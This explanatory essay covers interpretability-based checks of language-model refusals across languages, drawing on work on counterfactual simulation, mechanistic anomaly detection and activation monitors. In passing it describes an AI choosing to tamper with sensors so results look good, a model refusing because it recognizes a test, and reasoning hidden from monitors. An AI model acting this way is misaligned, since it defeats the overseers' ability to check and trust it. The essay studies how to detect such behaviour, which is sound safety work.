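Testing part of a mechanism is much easier in a network than in a village. The evaluator can write a dangerous request in Twi, run the model on it, record every activation, and run it again with one attention head's output replaced, all without endangering anyone. But a complete trace includes the model's output, so an evaluator who has one for the Twi request already knows whether the model refused and no longer needs the English results to predict it.

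A partial trace avoids this, but the evaluator has to decide where to stop. Khosrowi (2021) argues in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that the circle is a matter of degree. As researchers learn more about the target, the original study contributes less to the conclusion and may become nearly irrelevant. An evaluator can judge its contribution by asking whether the conclusion would change if the original result had been different. Later checks are more reliable but rely less on extrapolation. If an evaluator reads only heads A and B in Twi, the prediction depends heavily on what followed their response in English, but if the evaluator reads the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" just before the model picks its first word, the English results hardly matter.

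They also save little computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, three quarters of the layers have already run by the time of a check after layer 24. If the evaluator can write the prompt and judge the answer, it is usually simpler to let the model finish. Internal evidence is more useful in four other situations.

An evaluator may have too many inputs to run. A thousand dangerous topics in 7,000 languages, with ten wordings each, make 70 million prompts. An evaluator who can't run all of them can't trace the network's computation on all of them either. Internal evidence therefore helps only if it supports a claim about many prompts at once, as when Yip and colleagues used a network's weights to bound its error on every possible input. Such evidence can also help the evaluator choose which prompts to run. If the late route to refusal varies by language and hardly at all by topic, 1,000 tests spread over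 many languages will reveal more than 1,000 tests on different topics in English.

The evaluator may also be unable to build the input in advance. A model that has worked for a company for three weeks has a context full of real emails, files and its own earlier decisions. An evaluator can imitate such a context, but the model may respond to signs that it is an imitation. The real input exists only once the model is in use. A monitor could read the activations as the input arrives and stop the model before it acts, which could prevent harm even though the result comes too late for a safety report.

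In other cases the output exists but takes a lot of work to judge. The model can write 10,000 answers in Twi overnight, but someone who knows both Twi and chemistry has to decide which of them would help a person build a weapon. If an internal check can pick out the 500 most doubtful answers, the expert can start with those.

New inputs are hardest to check when the output looks fine whichever mechanism produced it. Suppose a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a test. It may have recognized the danger, or it may have recognized that the prompts came from a test. The refusals look the same either way, so more of them won't show which explanation is right, even though the two imply different behavior on real users' prompts.

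### Predicting whether an answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence from inside a model still helps predict which of its answers are correct when the inputs change. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each task, they started with an algorithm that earlier research had attributed to the model, at least in part, and used interchange interventions on ordinary prompts to locate the algorithm's variables in the activations. They then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos, rephrasing the question or changing the currency. The model's accuracy fell, and they measured how well several methods could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

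Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows for indirect object identification, where the key variable records which of the two names is the answer:

1. Collect ordinary sentences on which the model gives the right name.
2. Run the model on a new, altered sentence and record its answer and its activations for the key variable.
3. Copy those activations into the runs on the ordinary sentences.
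4. Count how often the model then gives the name in the matching position. If the new sentence's answer was the first name, for example, the model should now give the first name in each ordinary sentence.
5. Predict that the answer to the new sentence is correct if this happens nearly every time.

The method assumes that the model will probably answer correctly if it has computed the variable properly and incorrectly if it hasn't. A second method, value probing, trains a classifier on ordinary prompts to recognize the variable's possible values. If the classifier doesn't assign high confidence to any value on a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly.

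Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't depend on knowing the mechanism. One uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The other trains a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

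| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Classifier on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two others? (different currency) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object identification (names from another language) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (distracting text added) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
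| Following an instruction (rephrased prompt) | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and scored 13.84% higher than the earlier methods on average. Its lead was largest where researchers understood the algorithm well. On the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little more than their format, it was only slightly better than the model's confidence.

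The results support part of the evaluator's argument. Many internal signals predicted correct answers on ordinary prompts, but few still did after the prompts changed, and those were mostly the signals the model used to produce its answers. An evaluator looking for M in Twi should therefore rely on the parts of the model whose ablation changes refusals in English, rather than on every activation that accompanies refusals.

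But counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer to the new prompt to estimate whether that answer is right, so it doesn't predict what the model will do. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer, but less useful for refusals, which are usually obvious to anyone who reads them. Value probing can sometimes work from the prompt alone, which is closer to what the evaluator wants, but it was much less consistent. On names from another language, it did worse than the model's own confidence.

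The study also found that variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) were generally better predictors of correct answers, but this stopped being true as the IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers passed the intervention test but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In Twi, heads A and B might likewise respond to danger in every request, including the ones the model then answers, which is another reason to check a later stage.

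### Two mechanisms that pass the same test

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, discusses the situation in which outputs look fine either way. Christiano imagines an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after each possible action, and uses the predictions to choose actions with good results. The sensors might show happy people after an action because the people really are happy, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. If tampering is easier, the system may choose it when searching for actions whose predicted results look good.

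One proposed defense, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to learn how a model normally arrives at an output on trusted inputs and to raise an alarm when it arrives at the same output in a different way. The sensors normally show a coherent picture because they record a real scene, whereas a fake picture is coherent because somebody designed it to be. The defense works only if there is a practical way to tell from the model's internal activity which reason applies, and Christiano uses prime numbers to show how this condition could fail.

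The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. You pick a random whole number a smaller than n, compute aⁿ, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers fail quickly. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

To see why 561 passes, we need a fact about primes. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560:

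- 560 = 2 × 280, so a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- 560 = 10 × 56, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.
- 560 = 16 × 35, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder for each of the three primes. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0.) The difference between a⁵⁶¹ and a is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561, which means that 561 passes the test for every a. A prime such as 563 passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is 563 itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. Christiano regards these as two different mechanisms, even though 561 and 563 both pass the test.

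Testing random numbers would rarely reveal the problem, because there are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. But if someone asks a computer for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the Fermat test for every a, it can find only Carmichael numbers. Tampering with sensors could similarly be rare among random actions but common among the actions that a powerful search selects. Refusals have the same weakness, because people who want a harmful answer search for the unusual prompts that a model fails to refuse.

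A better test can separate the two cases. The Miller-Rabin test (which Christiano calls Rabin-Miller) looks at the steps on the way to aⁿ⁻¹. For n = 561 and a = 2, it starts from 2⁵⁶⁰ and keeps halving the exponent:

| Power | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2³⁵ | 263 |

Each remainder is the square of the one below it, minus a multiple of 561. So 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic (67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). When n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. For the prime 13, the remainders are 1 for 2¹², 12 for 2⁶ and 8 for 2³. The first one other than 1 is 12, which is n − 1, so 13 passes the test.

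The number 67 also shows how 561 factors. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, each prime factor of 561 must divide 66 or 68. The factors 3 and 11 divide 66, and 17 divides 68. If 561 were prime, it would have to divide 66 or 68 itself, which it doesn't. The intermediate steps therefore show that 561 is composite, while the Fermat test's final result does not. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of a show that it is composite, so the chance that it passes the test for ten randomly chosen values is less than one in a million.

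Christiano hoped that whenever two sufficiently different mechanisms lead to the same output, some efficient method can tell them apart. In favor of this, he knew of no clear counterexample, and even primes and Carmichael numbers turned out to be distinguishable. But the claim would cover every possible computation, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for counterexamples. Even if a method exists, people may be unable to find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests that also catch Carmichael numbers, and the Fermat test does not automatically lead to those better tests. Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that a formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

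To find out whether a model refuses because it recognizes danger or because it recognizes a test, an evaluator needs only a method that separates those two mechanisms, not the general claim. The evaluator can look for such a method by changing the format of the prompts and watching heads A and B. The general claim matters for mechanisms that nobody has thought of, because an evaluator can't design a test for those and has to rely on a method that detects any departure from M.

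### Internal monitors in use

AI developers already inspect activations to catch problems that the outputs don't reveal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this work at Anthropic. Developers can often detect misbehavior by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading the text may therefore catch less than it used to. Anthropic runs production monitors based on models' internal activity, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

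Lindsey's team has also shifted from trying to fully explain how networks work to research that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). An evaluator who waits for a complete account of M may therefore wait a long time. A claim that depends on a few well-tested parts is more realistic, if the evaluator also tests the model's behavior wherever possible.

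### A claim about refusals in Twi

Here is how an evaluator might write such a claim before reading any answers in Twi. The numbers are invented:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The model refused all of 3,000 English requests for help with weapons, in chats of under 2,000 tokens. |
| Grain | M consists of attention heads and groups of neurons. Heads A and B respond to the danger in a request, and neurons C turn their signal into a higher score for "Sorry". |
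| Settings | Each dangerous request has a harmless counterpart in the same language. M counts as present if A and B respond more strongly to the dangerous one, and if replacing their outputs to C with those from the harmless one lowers C's activation by at least half. |
| Input class | Requests for help with weapons in Twi, in chats of under 2,000 tokens, on which M is present. The model has the same weights as in the English tests, without compression or further training. |
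| Prediction | The model gives harmful answers to at most 2% of these requests. |
| Refuting observation | Seven or more harmful answers to 150 requests drawn at random from the input class. |

The settings are defined only by effects inside the network, so they don't require assuming a refusal. Comparing Twi inputs only with other Twi inputs avoids mistaking a difference in language for a response to danger.

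The threshold for refuting the claim that the true rate of harmful answers is below 2% is seven or more in a sample of 150, which allows for bad luck. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the sample will contain three harmful answers on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the sample contains none, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. If it contains one to six, the evaluator needs more tests to settle the question.

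A harmful answer on a request where M is absent doesn't refute the claim, because the claim doesn't cover that request. For the same reason, a claim that survives its test can still leave users in danger. If M is present on a share s of the Twi requests, and the model might answer all the others, the overall rate of harmful answers could be as high as

0.02s + (1 − s)

This is about 3% when M is present on 99% of the requests. When M is present on 90%, it is 11.8%, and nearly all of that comes from requests the claim doesn't cover. The evaluator should therefore report s next to the claim and test those requests directly. Measuring s requires only the prompts and the network's activations, so the evaluator can do it before a Twi speaker judges any answers.
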